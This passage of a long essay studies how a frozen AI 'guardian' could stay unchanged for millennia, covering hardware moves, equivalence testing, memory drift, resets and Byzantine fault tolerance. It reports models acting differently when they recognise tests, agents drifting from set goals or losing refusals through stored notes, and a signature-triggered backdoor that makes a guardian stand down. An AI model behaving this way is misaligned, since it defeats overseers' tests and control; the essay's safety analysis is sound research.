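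A word-by-word comparison with a deterministic reference, on the same inputs and batch sizes, would have exposed the compiler error directly. It would probably have missed the routing error unless it ran on live traffic, since each server may have been working as designed.

### Mechanisms and goals

A stricter test is whether the two networks have the same internal mechanisms, meaning that each important part of one has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same things and has the same effect on later computation. Researchers can look for counterparts by comparing the networks' internal activity on the same inputs, then test each match by switching off both parts and checking whether the outputs change in the same way.

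If an engineer swaps two units in one layer along with all their connections, the weight file and its hash change, but the network still computes the same thing in the same way, apart from rounding. A reimplementation can also give the same answers through a different mechanism, as when a table of stored answers replaces a program that computed them.

A partial check of mechanisms can pass even when behaviour has changed badly. Kadadekar also measured the direction associated with refusing in the models' internal activity. In every compressed model tested this way, the direction stayed almost the same as in the original (similarity above 0.97, where 1 is identical), even though some of these models had stopped refusing most harmful requests.

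After an ordinary hardware move, the operators can compare the agent's mechanisms with the original's by checking that the values after each layer match. They need to understand the mechanisms only if the network itself is new, as it is after distillation.

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from that long-term aim towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Researchers have made more progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

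*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these translators. One model turns a snapshot of the network's activity into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the snapshot. The method revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

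Other researchers are more hopeful about reading networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. If this work succeeds, operators may be able to compare a student network with its teacher part by part, which is not yet possible for a whole model.

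The loosest standard on the list is that the copy has the same goals, meaning it tries to bring about the same outcomes, even in situations nobody has tested. A much more capable AI with the guardian's goals would meet this standard but fail all the others if it made different decisions because it saw dangers the original would have missed.

The reverse case is more worrying, since an agent with different goals may give all the right answers during a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Lindsey expects problems to become harder to find by reading what models write, because newer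 models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. A frozen guardian won't become more capable in this way, but its operators will have the problem from the first day if its makers start with such a model.

### Differences that no test will find

No general method can decide whether any two programs compute the same function. For two neural networks with inputs of limited length, someone could in principle compare the outputs on every input. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test.

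A cleverer method would have to use the structure of the networks. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) considers a common type in which each unit passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. An efficient method can always tell whether two such networks are equivalent if they have one layer between input and output, but with two or more such layers the problem is coNP-complete. Running both networks on an input where they differ quickly confirms the difference, but no known method can always quickly find such an input or show that none exists. A method that could would prove that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP), which most experts believe is false. Allowing a tolerance doesn't help, because *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*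 (2021) shows that proving two networks stay within a given tolerance of each other is also coNP-complete.

If one network always outputs zero and another outputs zero for every input except one 40-digit code, a tester who sees only their outputs has to find the code to tell them apart.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, turned this into a method of attack. Their construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key creates signatures and a public key checks them:

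1. The attacker adds a check to the model that looks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of some numbers.
2. If there is no valid signature, the model answers exactly as before.
3. If there is one, the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key, so a tester who lacks it can query the original and altered models as often as they like and never find an input on which the two differ. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that gets its loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier, who could then sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. For a guardian, the signature could be hidden in the last digits of a sensor reading and could cause the guardian to stand down.

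This result covers testers who see only inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the altered program might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from people who have the full weights and training data, but only for two training methods, both much simpler than those behind today's language models. They showed how to make the signature-based kind survive further training. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 follow-up by Goldwasser and three others on removing backdoors without first detecting them.

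A trustworthy move to new hardware is still possible despite the hardness results and the backdoors. The hardness results cover the worst case for a method that must handle any two networks. Operators who keep the same weights and translate the program one step at a time can prove each step correct, as in translation validation, so they never have to compare two finished networks from scratch. A proof that covers every input also covers signed ones, so it would fail if someone had added a backdoor during the translation. The operators lose this protection if they accept a rebuilt guardian because it passed their tests, especially if they don't fully trust whoever rebuilt it.

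### Adding up 2,000 small changes

Suppose the operators decide that 99.9% agreement is good enough. At each move they compare the new version with the one it replaces, and each time 0.1% of yes-or-no decisions flip at random. A decision that flips twice returns to its original answer, so after n moves the share of decisions that differ from the first version is

(1 − 0.998ⁿ) / 2

| Moves | Years, at five per move | Disagreement if each copy comes from the one before | Disagreement if each copy comes from the master |
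| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 500 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 49% | 0.1% |

At 50% disagreement, the guardian's answers would match the original's no more often than coin tosses would. Nobody would have noticed the drift, since every version passed its test. If each version is made from the master copy, disagreement with the original doesn't build up, though two successive versions can differ from each other by about 0.2%.

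The 49% is calculated as if every decision were equally likely to flip, but real flips mostly affect close decisions. Suppose instead that each move adds a small random shift to the scores. Many of the shifts cancel, so the total after 2,000 moves is only about √2,000, or 45, times as large as a single shift. The share of changed decisions grows in proportion while the total shift remains small, which gives about 4.5%. But if all the shifts go in the same direction, the total is 2,000 times as large as a single shift. A guardian that started by answering "no" to 90% of requests could end by answering "yes" to all of them. Hardware that always cuts off extra digits, as some GPUs' matrix units do, might cause such shifts.

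The problem is a version of the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) gives examples from computing, including quicksort, which sorts a list by choosing one item, the pivot, dividing the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeating the process on each part. A common variant uses the middle value of three items as the first pivot. Using five items instead of three seems a trivial change, and so does using seven instead of five. But if the number keeps growing until it includes the whole list, finding the first pivot is practically as hard as sorting everything, and few people would still call the result ordinary quicksort. Each version can reasonably be judged the same as the one before it, even when the last is not the same as the first.

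In practice, a guardian's operators would again measure every version against the master, or against the reference specification if the original hardware is gone. They would also need a fixed limit on total disagreement, such as 0.1%, that they don't relax even if the previous version was already at 0.09%.

### What makes two programs the same

Many people think of an algorithm as an abstract object that different programs can implement. On this view, the guardian is the abstract object, and a new machine runs the same guardian if it implements that object correctly. This suits a guardian with a complete reference specification, because a machine either follows the specification or doesn't. But the makers still have to decide what to put in the specification. If they include every rounding step, a harmless difference in the last digit makes a different agent, whereas if they include only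 the instructions and the task, a completely different network could count as the same agent.

Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes a range of standards for when two programs count as the same. Under the strictest, no two programs are the same, and under the loosest, any two that compute the same function are. Yanofsky calls the choice between them "really a subjective decision".

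Blass and colleagues go further and argue that no single precise relation can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, repeated subtraction gives 30, 12, 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. Division with remainders gives 12 and then 6. A variant that measures the distance to the nearest multiple of 18 gives 6 in one step, because 48 is 6 away from 54. People call all of these Euclid's algorithm, although they have different intermediate steps and take different amounts of time.

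That argument is convincing for the everyday idea of an algorithm, but it is less of a problem for a guardian than it may appear. Bit-exactness is a precise relation and doesn't weaken along a chain of versions. If each version gives the same bits as the one before, the last gives the same bits as the first. Blass and colleagues would presumably say that bit-exactness is too strict to match what people mean by "the same". That is true, but the makers can choose a stricter standard than ordinary language requires. The argument applies fully only once the makers give up exactness, because every weaker standard requires deciding which differences matter.

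*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later work with the same main title, proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs, based on chains of changes that preserve what a program computes. A guardian that isn't bit-exact needs a distance that also covers changes in output, such as the share of decisions on which two versions disagree. If versions A and B disagree on 0.1% of decisions, and so do B and C, then A and C can disagree on at most 0.2%. The makers can use such a distance to track how disagreement accumulates across versions and to set a limit on it. They still have to choose which decisions to count and how to weight them.

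Blass and colleagues suggest that sameness depends on purpose. If one program needs far more memory than another, the two may count as the same for someone with a large computer but as different for someone programming a phone. By the same reasoning, the definition of sameness for a guardian should include speed, while the wording of its reports probably doesn't matter much. Some disagreement over borderline cases may also be tolerable, as in the weapons ban that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine. A purpose-based standard might therefore require the old and new versions to agree on all of a large set of clear cases, allow them to disagree on a small fixed share of close ones, and set a deadline for each type of decision.

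This standard seems to measure what the makers care about, and it is probably the best one available if exactness is impossible. Its weakness is that someone has to interpret the guardian's purpose. Over 10,000 years, hundreds of generations of operators will do this, each with its own idea of which differences are harmless and perhaps with an interest in the answer. The makers can reduce this problem by writing down the test cases, the distance measure and the limits at the start. Bit-exactness avoids the problem almost entirely because operators in any century can check the bits without agreeing on what the guardian is for, even though most of those bits are unimportant.

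## Memory, new information and a changing world

*AGI and Lock-in* points out that error correction can't stop a guardian from changing through what it learns. The guardian's decisions depend on its notes as well as its weights, so it can change even if every new machine reproduces its arithmetic exactly.

### A century of notes

Suppose the guardian writes 1,000 words of notes a day. After a hundred years it has 36.5 million words, or roughly 50 million tokens. If it can read a million tokens at once, it can consult about 2% of its notes for any one decision. So it has to search or summarise them, and its behaviour will depend on what it finds or keeps.

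Suppose that in year 3 the guardian notes that a convoy crossed the northern bridge at night without lights, and that the health ministry confirmed by telephone that the trucks carried vaccines. Its summary for that year mentions unlit convoys with medical supplies. Its summary for the decade, written from the yearly ones, describes night convoys on the bridge as harmless. In year 60 the guardian lets an armed convoy through without making the telephone call it would have made in year 1. Each summary was a fairly reasonable condensation of the text it was based on. The replicas agree because they all read the same notes, and the hash check passes because the notes are exactly what the guardian wrote.

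*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift and proposes measuring it by comparing an agent's current memory with a trusted record of the facts. A guardian can easily store such a record. At six bytes a word, 10,000 years of notes would take up about 22 gigabytes, around 1% of the space its weights take up. The guardian could then write every new summary from the original entries rather than from older summaries, so that distortions don't build up.

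The guardian's instructions should be stored separately from the summaries. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites evidence that compressing an agent's history can silently erase safety rules it received at the start. A program that keeps whatever helps with the current task is likely to drop a rule that hasn't come up for years.

### Experiments on drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while news articles and emails pushed towards a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. The drift score measured how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal than in a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. All four models drifted. With a simply worded profit goal, the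 scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced them considerably.

Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test, and every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But several of them drifted when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 steps, and some continued its bad trades. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions halfway through, and two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept pursuing the old one. Inherited drift matters for a guardian because it will spend nearly all its life reading records of its own earlier conduct, including its mistakes.

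Stored experience can also weaken safety training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems three times and write down the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4% with them. Adding a reminder that the notes were for reference only, and that the agent must decide for itself, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

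The change can be sudden. In the same study, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. A guardian that was once praised for standing down might likewise learn to associate standing down with praise, and an annual inspection could detect the change too late.

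What an agent reads and discusses affects its opinions too. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading texts from the opposing side. When the models did their own research, they changed only 2 to 11% of their stated positions, though their choices of action shifted by 8 to 25%. Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to good arguments, but the percentages don't measure this.

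Changes caused by irrelevant memories are harder to excuse. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a wish to save money, then set tasks where those traits should not have mattered. The models chose worse settings for their tools in 38 to 83% of cases, compared with 5 to 12% when the memories were neutral. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports medium to large effects of the same kind on open-ended advice. Further training reduced these effects but did not remove them.

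An agent can also lose track of facts. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran over 400 simulations of 50 to 200 sessions each, with ten memory systems. Accuracy generally fell over time, and a fluent answer could hide that the information was no longer in memory. Agents did badly on questions that depended on a series of updates, such as how often a value had changed, even when they had the full history. A guardian should probably leave such counting to an ordinary program.

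These experiments are far shorter than a guardian's task. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world called Emergence World because changes in behaviour may take weeks or months to appear. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Emergence World ran for two weeks, while another project, AI Village, had run for 435 days, four hours at a time. It is unclear whether drift would level off or continue over a century.

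### The model, the machine and the thread

Whether drift matters depends partly on what the makers want to preserve. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what a person is talking to when they talk to an AI system. One candidate is the model, an abstract object that many computers can run at once. Another is a hardware instance, a particular machine running the model. A third is a thread, the series of hardware instances that handle one conversation. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) lists a fourth, the virtual instance, a running copy that a service may spread over several machines.

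Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the thread and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which looks like one cart to the customer even though computers around the world maintain it.

For a fixed task, the model and its instructions matter most. The hardware instance hardly matters, since operators will replace it about 2,000 times. The thread contains facts the guardian needs, but it is also the part that drifts, so the makers would want to keep the facts and discard the rest.

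Nobody knows whether the system has interests of its own, but if it does, the order may be reversed. *Model weight preservation* argues that keeping a model's weights may not keep alive anyone who could benefit. If scientists used a dead man's DNA to create new people with happy lives, he would not survive as one of them. Similarly, an AI individual might be a thread that ends when operators delete its memory, even if they keep the weights.

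The essay also considers the view that an individual survives in any successor if it causes that successor to share most of its psychology. On this view, copying weights from one machine to the next would count as survival. But a guardian's operators should load each new machine from the master copy to stop errors from accumulating, so the old machine plays no part in producing its successor. The safest way to preserve the guardian for its task therefore might not preserve the individual, if there is one.

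### Resets and fresh judges

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several ways to limit drift, all of which give more power to copies that have learned less. This makes the guardian more predictable but somewhat less competent.

The simplest approach is to reset the agent. Operators test one state of it thoroughly, let it work for a limited time, then delete what it has accumulated and reload the tested state. This gives the agent less time to drift, and testers only need to consider short histories, but the agent also forgets what it has learned.

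*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback by giving agents up to 40 tasks in one continuous session and comparing them with agents that started afresh for each task. The continuous agents wrote 20 to 60% less text per task because they reused earlier work, but they weren't more accurate. On average, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well in both conditions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did 5.9 percentage points worse in the continuous session. In eight of nine comparisons, the continuous agents also succeeded less consistently when the researchers repeated a task.

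Reused work sometimes contained mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and it kept using the script in later tasks. Runs whose scripts had fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had found everything. Resets would have removed the bad scripts along with the good ones. An agent could solve every task in this study from scratch, but a guardian couldn't notice a slow military build-up over thirty years that way, so it would need to keep its factual records through each reset.

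A reset also has to cover more than the instructions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's description of itself from cautious to decisive, let it collect memories, then restored the old description but left the memories in place. The agent's decisiveness score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the increase remained. The experiment had only five test tasks and another model did the scoring, but the result fits those of Menon and Shao.

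For a difficult decision, operators can start a fresh copy from the original state and ask it to judge. They give it only the facts the case requires, so nothing else in the guardian's history can influence it. This works well when the briefing is short. After 5,000 years, a fresh copy might have to learn new languages, countries and weapons before it could understand the question, and by then it would no longer be as close to the original state. Its judgment would also depend heavily on whoever wrote the briefing.

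To check the briefing, operators can start many fresh copies and give each one the evidence in a different order or with a different summary. The copies can also discuss the case and suggest how to brief others. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than the evidence is affecting them. Ten pieces of evidence have about 3.6 million possible orders, but a sample is usually enough. If 30% of the orders would lead to a different verdict, 20 copies with random orders have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing this. Using 20 copies takes 20 times the computation and adds some delay. Operators still have to reach a decision when the copies disagree, and the test won't detect an argument that misleads in every order.

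A less-informed copy of the agent could also review the decisions of a better-informed one. The reviewer sees the proposed action and perhaps a short summary, but not the material that might have caused the drift. If it finds that the action breaks a rule it never wanted broken, it can block the action or call for an investigation. It will reject some good decisions because it doesn't know the reasons for them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect reviewers to prevent catastrophic actions rather than to judge every action correctly. But a guardian can cause a catastrophe by failing to act, so its makers would have to decide which actions a reviewer may block and for how long.

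A very cautious institution could go further and keep its AIs away from any argument or discovery that seems to change their values. It might even halt philosophical or technological progress. This would protect the institution's goals but have enormous drawbacks. For example, a guardian that avoided learning about new weapons could hardly protect anyone from them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that the frequent resets and some of the tests they propose would be seriously wrong if applied to human minds, and that AI systems may also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count. They leave the ethical question open, but suggest designers might be able to create minds that such treatment doesn't harm. They also want to know what unscrupulous people could do. On Chalmers's view, a reset might end one individual and start another. Operators could archive the old thread's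 memory instead of deleting it, which would at least keep open the possibility of resuming the thread.

### When a goal no longer fits the world

A guardian can also keep its goal word for word after the goal no longer has a clear meaning. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is an agent's model of what the world consists of. If an agent replaces its model and its goal refers to things in the old one, it has to translate the goal before it can plan.

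In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right and see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A program looks for the translation between the two models that best preserves their predictions. To test a translation, the program converts the agent's position into the old model, predicts the result of each possible step there, converts that result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what the agent would see. The second and third columns below show the best translation it found. The last column applies this translation to a different goal, standing at the second location from the left.

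| New location | Matching old location | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is still clear because the right end is easy to identify. The other goal becomes unclear because location 3 now half counts as the second location. Measuring the corridor further would not settle this, because the makers never considered a corridor with five locations.

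A guardian told to prevent mass killing could face the same difficulty if some people in year 4,000 exist as software, and someone proposes to switch them off and restart them a century later. Its frozen weights would still contain the old idea of killing, but that idea might not make clear whether the shutdown counts. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Even a fast version would only find the translation that predicts best, which may not be the one the makers would have wanted.

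De Blanc also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor reports, because the list of possible reports doesn't change. But these reports are only a proxy for the world the makers care about, and a guardian with such a goal could achieve it by tampering with its sensors. The makers would probably do better to specify many clear cases and have the guardian refer unclear ones to people through the protected channel for authorised changes.

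### Whether a goal can be stored separately

Drift would be much less of a problem if an agent's goal were separate from the rest of its thinking. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* suggested that values would then stay fixed by default, without any special institution to protect them. Finnveden agreed that operators could preserve such a goal by storing it in a file with enough redundancy and error correction, which would make most of the precautions against drift irrelevant. But he had mostly been imagining agents whose goals can't be separated this way.

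*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are very complex and mostly implicit, because living things acquired them through many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations. No single formula could therefore replace them. The argument is more convincing for human values in general than for a narrow task, but even a narrow task needs judgement about what counts as an attack or an acceptable risk.

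In *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that keeping a goal separate from the rest of the agent would be a weakness. If a goal is only a sentence in an agent's instructions, deleting the sentence removes the goal. A person's honesty, by contrast, is spread through habits, memories and relationships, and would probably grow back if part of it were lost. Goertzel wants AI systems to "possess" goals in this sense, so that their ordinary thinking restores a damaged goal.

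Goertzel's argument depends on whether repair keeps up with damage. Suppose each change moves an agent one unit away from its goal, and repair halves the distance before the next change. The distance then never exceeds two units, however many changes occur. Without repair, it could reach 2,000 units after 2,000 changes. He adds that the agent also needs a check on deliberate changes, because one large approved change could destroy the memories from which the goal would regrow. He proposes to damage copies of an agent in controlled ways and measure how well they recover, but has not yet run these experiments.

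For a guardian, this seems worse than outside repair. Operators can restore its weights and instructions exactly from the master copy, but a goal that regrows from memories will reflect any distortions in them. Regrowth would also make a bad goal hard to remove. In Tallam's experiment, much of the unwanted decisiveness remained after the sentence that caused it was gone.

Freezing the weights also makes the dispute less important. If the guardian's values are spread through a trillion weights, operators can preserve them by preserving all the weights, without knowing where the values are or keeping a separate goal file. They still have to control how the guardian's memory affects the way it applies those values.

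### What "unchanged" can mean for an agent that learns

The guardian's action can be written as

action = A(weights, instructions, memory, situation)

Bit-exact hardware preserves the function A, and the archive preserves the weights and instructions, but the memory has to change. The guardian could never learn the health ministry's new telephone number if the makers required it to take the same action in the same situation whatever its memory contained. But if they accepted every effect of memory, they would also have to accept the guardian's decision about the armed convoy.

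A reasonable standard between these is that the guardian is unchanged if it acts as a fresh copy of the original would, given the same situation and the relevant facts. It may know more than it did in year 1, but its decisions should not depend on the order in which it learned things, on past praise or on a badly written summary.

Operators can test this on a sample of decisions by giving a fresh copy the situation and the relevant original entries, then comparing its action with the working guardian's. In the convoy case, the fresh copy would read that the guardian had telephoned the ministry the first time, and would presumably telephone again. The working guardian didn't, so the operators would have found drift. If both had telephoned using the new number, the guardian would only have learned the number, not drifted.

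The test is less exact than comparing bits, because someone has to choose the relevant facts. The working guardian may have noticed something important that the briefing leaves out, so people would need to investigate each disagreement rather than always side with the fresh copy.

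## Replacing the machines while the agent keeps running

A guardian can't stop work while its operators change its machines, because a disaster could strike during the gap. The operators therefore run several replicas and replace them one at a time. This works only if the replicas have the same memory as well as the same weights, so that a new machine can take over in the middle of a task.

### Keeping replicas identical

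The standard method is state-machine replication. A state machine is a program that stores values, takes requests one at a time, and responds to each by changing its values, producing output, or both. Schneider explains in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) that the method works because if the replicas start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, every working replica does the same thing. The program has to be deterministic, which for a guardian means following its reference specification exactly.

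The order in which replicas process requests matters even when the requests are simple. Suppose the guardian raises the alarm when a reading exceeds 5, and two messages arrive almost together. One changes the threshold to 8 and the other reports a reading of 6. A replica that processes the reading first raises the alarm, while one that processes the new threshold first does not. Both have worked correctly, but their memories now differ.

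The guardian's program also can't read a sensor or clock directly, since two replicas would read it at slightly different times and could get different values. Schneider has a separate program read the sensor and send the value to every replica as a request. If up to two of five sensors may be faulty, the operators can use the middle reading, which always falls within the range of the working sensors' readings.

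### Why surviving f faults takes 3f + 1 replicas

If broken machines only stopped, f + 1 replicas would be enough to survive f failures. If they can also give wrong answers, voting on the output requires 2f + 1. But the replicas must also agree on the order of requests, which generally requires 3f + 1 when faulty replicas can send conflicting messages to the others and the network can delay messages.

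*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives a short argument that a system needs more than 3f replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. Up to f of the n replicas may never answer, so the system must be able to proceed with n − f replies. But the silent replicas may be working and just slow, in which case f of the replies could come from faulty machines and only n − 2f from working ones. The replies from working machines must outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f. If one machine is faulty, a system of three might have to choose between one correct reply and one false one, while a system of four gets at least two correct replies and at most one false one.

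Fewer replicas can be enough if messages carry unforgeable signatures and always arrive within a known time. Castro and Liskov consider it dangerous to rely on such a time limit, because an attacker could delay working replicas until the others exclude them as faulty.

A guardian with seven replicas can therefore tolerate two arbitrary faults. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, one replica numbers the requests, and the others act on a request only when five of the seven agree on its number. Any two groups of five share at least three replicas, and at least one of those is working correctly, so two different requests can't get the same number. A device that carries out the guardian's commands waits until three replicas have sent the same command, since at least one of them must be working correctly. The protocol made a test file server only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

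More than two machines will fail in 10,000 years, but the limit applies only to faults that exist at the same time. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a system that restarts its replicas in turn and repairs their stored state, even if nobody suspects a fault, because a machine an attacker controls may behave normally until it can do damage. The system survives any number of faults over its lifetime if fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one short window, normally 2 to 10 minutes in the paper's tests. Restarting doesn't repair a worn chip, so the guardian's operators also have to replace machines.

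### One replacement, step by step

If each of the seven machines lasts five years, the operators replace one about every eight and a half months, or 14,000 in 10,000 years. Each replacement could go as follows:

1. They load the weights, instructions and programs onto the new machine from the master copy, and check the hashes.
2. They replay recorded inputs and compare the results with those of earlier machines.
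3. They copy the guardian's memory from a running replica, and accept it only if at least three replicas report the same hash for it.
4. They run the new machine alongside the others for a year. It receives every live request, but its answers don't count.
5. They admit it as an eighth voter.
6. They retire one old machine, cancel its cryptographic keys and disconnect it from the guardian's tools.
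7. They keep the retired machine running without a vote for another year, and save a copy of the memory from before the change.

| Check | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes of the loaded files | Decayed, miscopied or substituted data | Mistranslated programs, faulty chips |
| Replayed inputs | Different rounding, translation errors, frequent chip faults | Rare faults, situations missing from the record |
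| Hash of the memory | False or damaged memory in up to two replicas | Errors that every replica has recorded |
| A year without a vote | Slow answers, bad connections, early hardware failures | Faults that develop later |
| Voting with the others | Later errors in up to two machines | Errors that more machines share |

Even after the memory is copied, the new machine can miss some requests. If the copy includes everything up to request 1,000, and the first request to reach the new machine directly is number 1,004, the new machine never sees requests 1,001 to 1,003. Schneider therefore has an old replica forward new requests until the new machine receives them all directly.

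Waiting a year before giving the new machine a vote is worthwhile because many of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed only after months of use. At one decision a second, the machine makes about 32 million decisions in that year, enough for a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects one decision in ten million.

Adding the new machine before removing the old one also matters, because six voters can tolerate only one arbitrary fault. Eight can still tolerate two, though six of them must then agree on each request. The change of membership is itself a numbered request, such as "machine 8 votes from request 5,000,000", so all the replicas switch at the same point.

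If the new machine turns out to be faulty, the operators can give the old one its vote back. They may also have to restore the saved memory and replay the requests received since it was saved. They can't undo anything the guardian has done in the meantime.

### When a whole generation shares a defect

Suppose a new processor design makes the same mistake on every chip. When two of the seven machines use it, the other five outvote them. Once a third machine uses it, a device that acts on three matching commands can receive three identical wrong ones. After five years all seven machines could have the defect and agree on the wrong command.

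Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and suggest giving each one different software, a different administrator and a different password. The operators could also limit each processor design to two replicas. Seven replicas would then need at least four designs, all following the same reference specification so that their results match bit for bit.

If the only suitable design is new, the only protection left is the retired machines and the recorded results. When a retired machine gives a different result from all seven voters, counting votes cannot settle which result is right, so the operators have to work through the disputed calculation on a slow, simple machine built directly from the specification.

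### Repairing Voyager 1

NASA's Voyager 1 probe, launched in 1977, shows how hard repair becomes when nobody can replace the hardware. On 14 November 2023 it stopped sending readable data, though it still received commands. Engineers got the probe to send back the memory of the computer that packages its data, and found about 3% of that memory corrupted (NASA, 2024).

A single 256-bit chip caused Voyager 1's failure, according to EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft*. The chip held one bit of each of 256 words, so its failure corrupted all 256, including part of the program. The backup computer's memory had failed in 1981.

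No free space in the remaining memory was large enough for the lost code. The engineers divided it into pieces, stored them in different places and added instructions to jump between them. They also had to correct every reference to the old locations. If another part of the program jumped to line 700 and that line had moved to 2,100, they had to change the number in the jump. They had no emulator or test hardware left, so they could check the new code only by reading it. They sent the first part on 18 April 2024, and two days later they learned that it had worked.

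The project had also lost much of its knowledge. *Termination Shock* (Roeder, 2024) describes a team of about a dozen people, many of them part-time, with no flight-software engineers. The laboratory brought in experts from other projects, persuaded some retired staff to return, and searched old paper records. Project manager Suzanne Dodd said of written records that "you can't capture everything that you've learnt".

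Engineers did not fully fix Voyager 1's earlier fault until June 2024, and the probe now has a new one. In October 2026 it went silent for about two days and then recovered without help, according to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that it stopped sending data on 14 November. Its radio signal still arrives but carries no data, according to Foust's *Light-day journey* (2026). The probe is now one light-day away, so engineers wait two days for the result of each command. NASA was still looking for the cause of the fault on 27 November, according to Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026).

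After the 2024 repair, the program did the same job as before, but its bits no longer matched the original. A guardian's operators would do better to discard a machine with a dead chip than to rearrange the code around the chip, because they could then keep comparing every machine's code with the master copy. They also need to keep a working emulator and test machine for every design in use.

### Factories and the errors they copy

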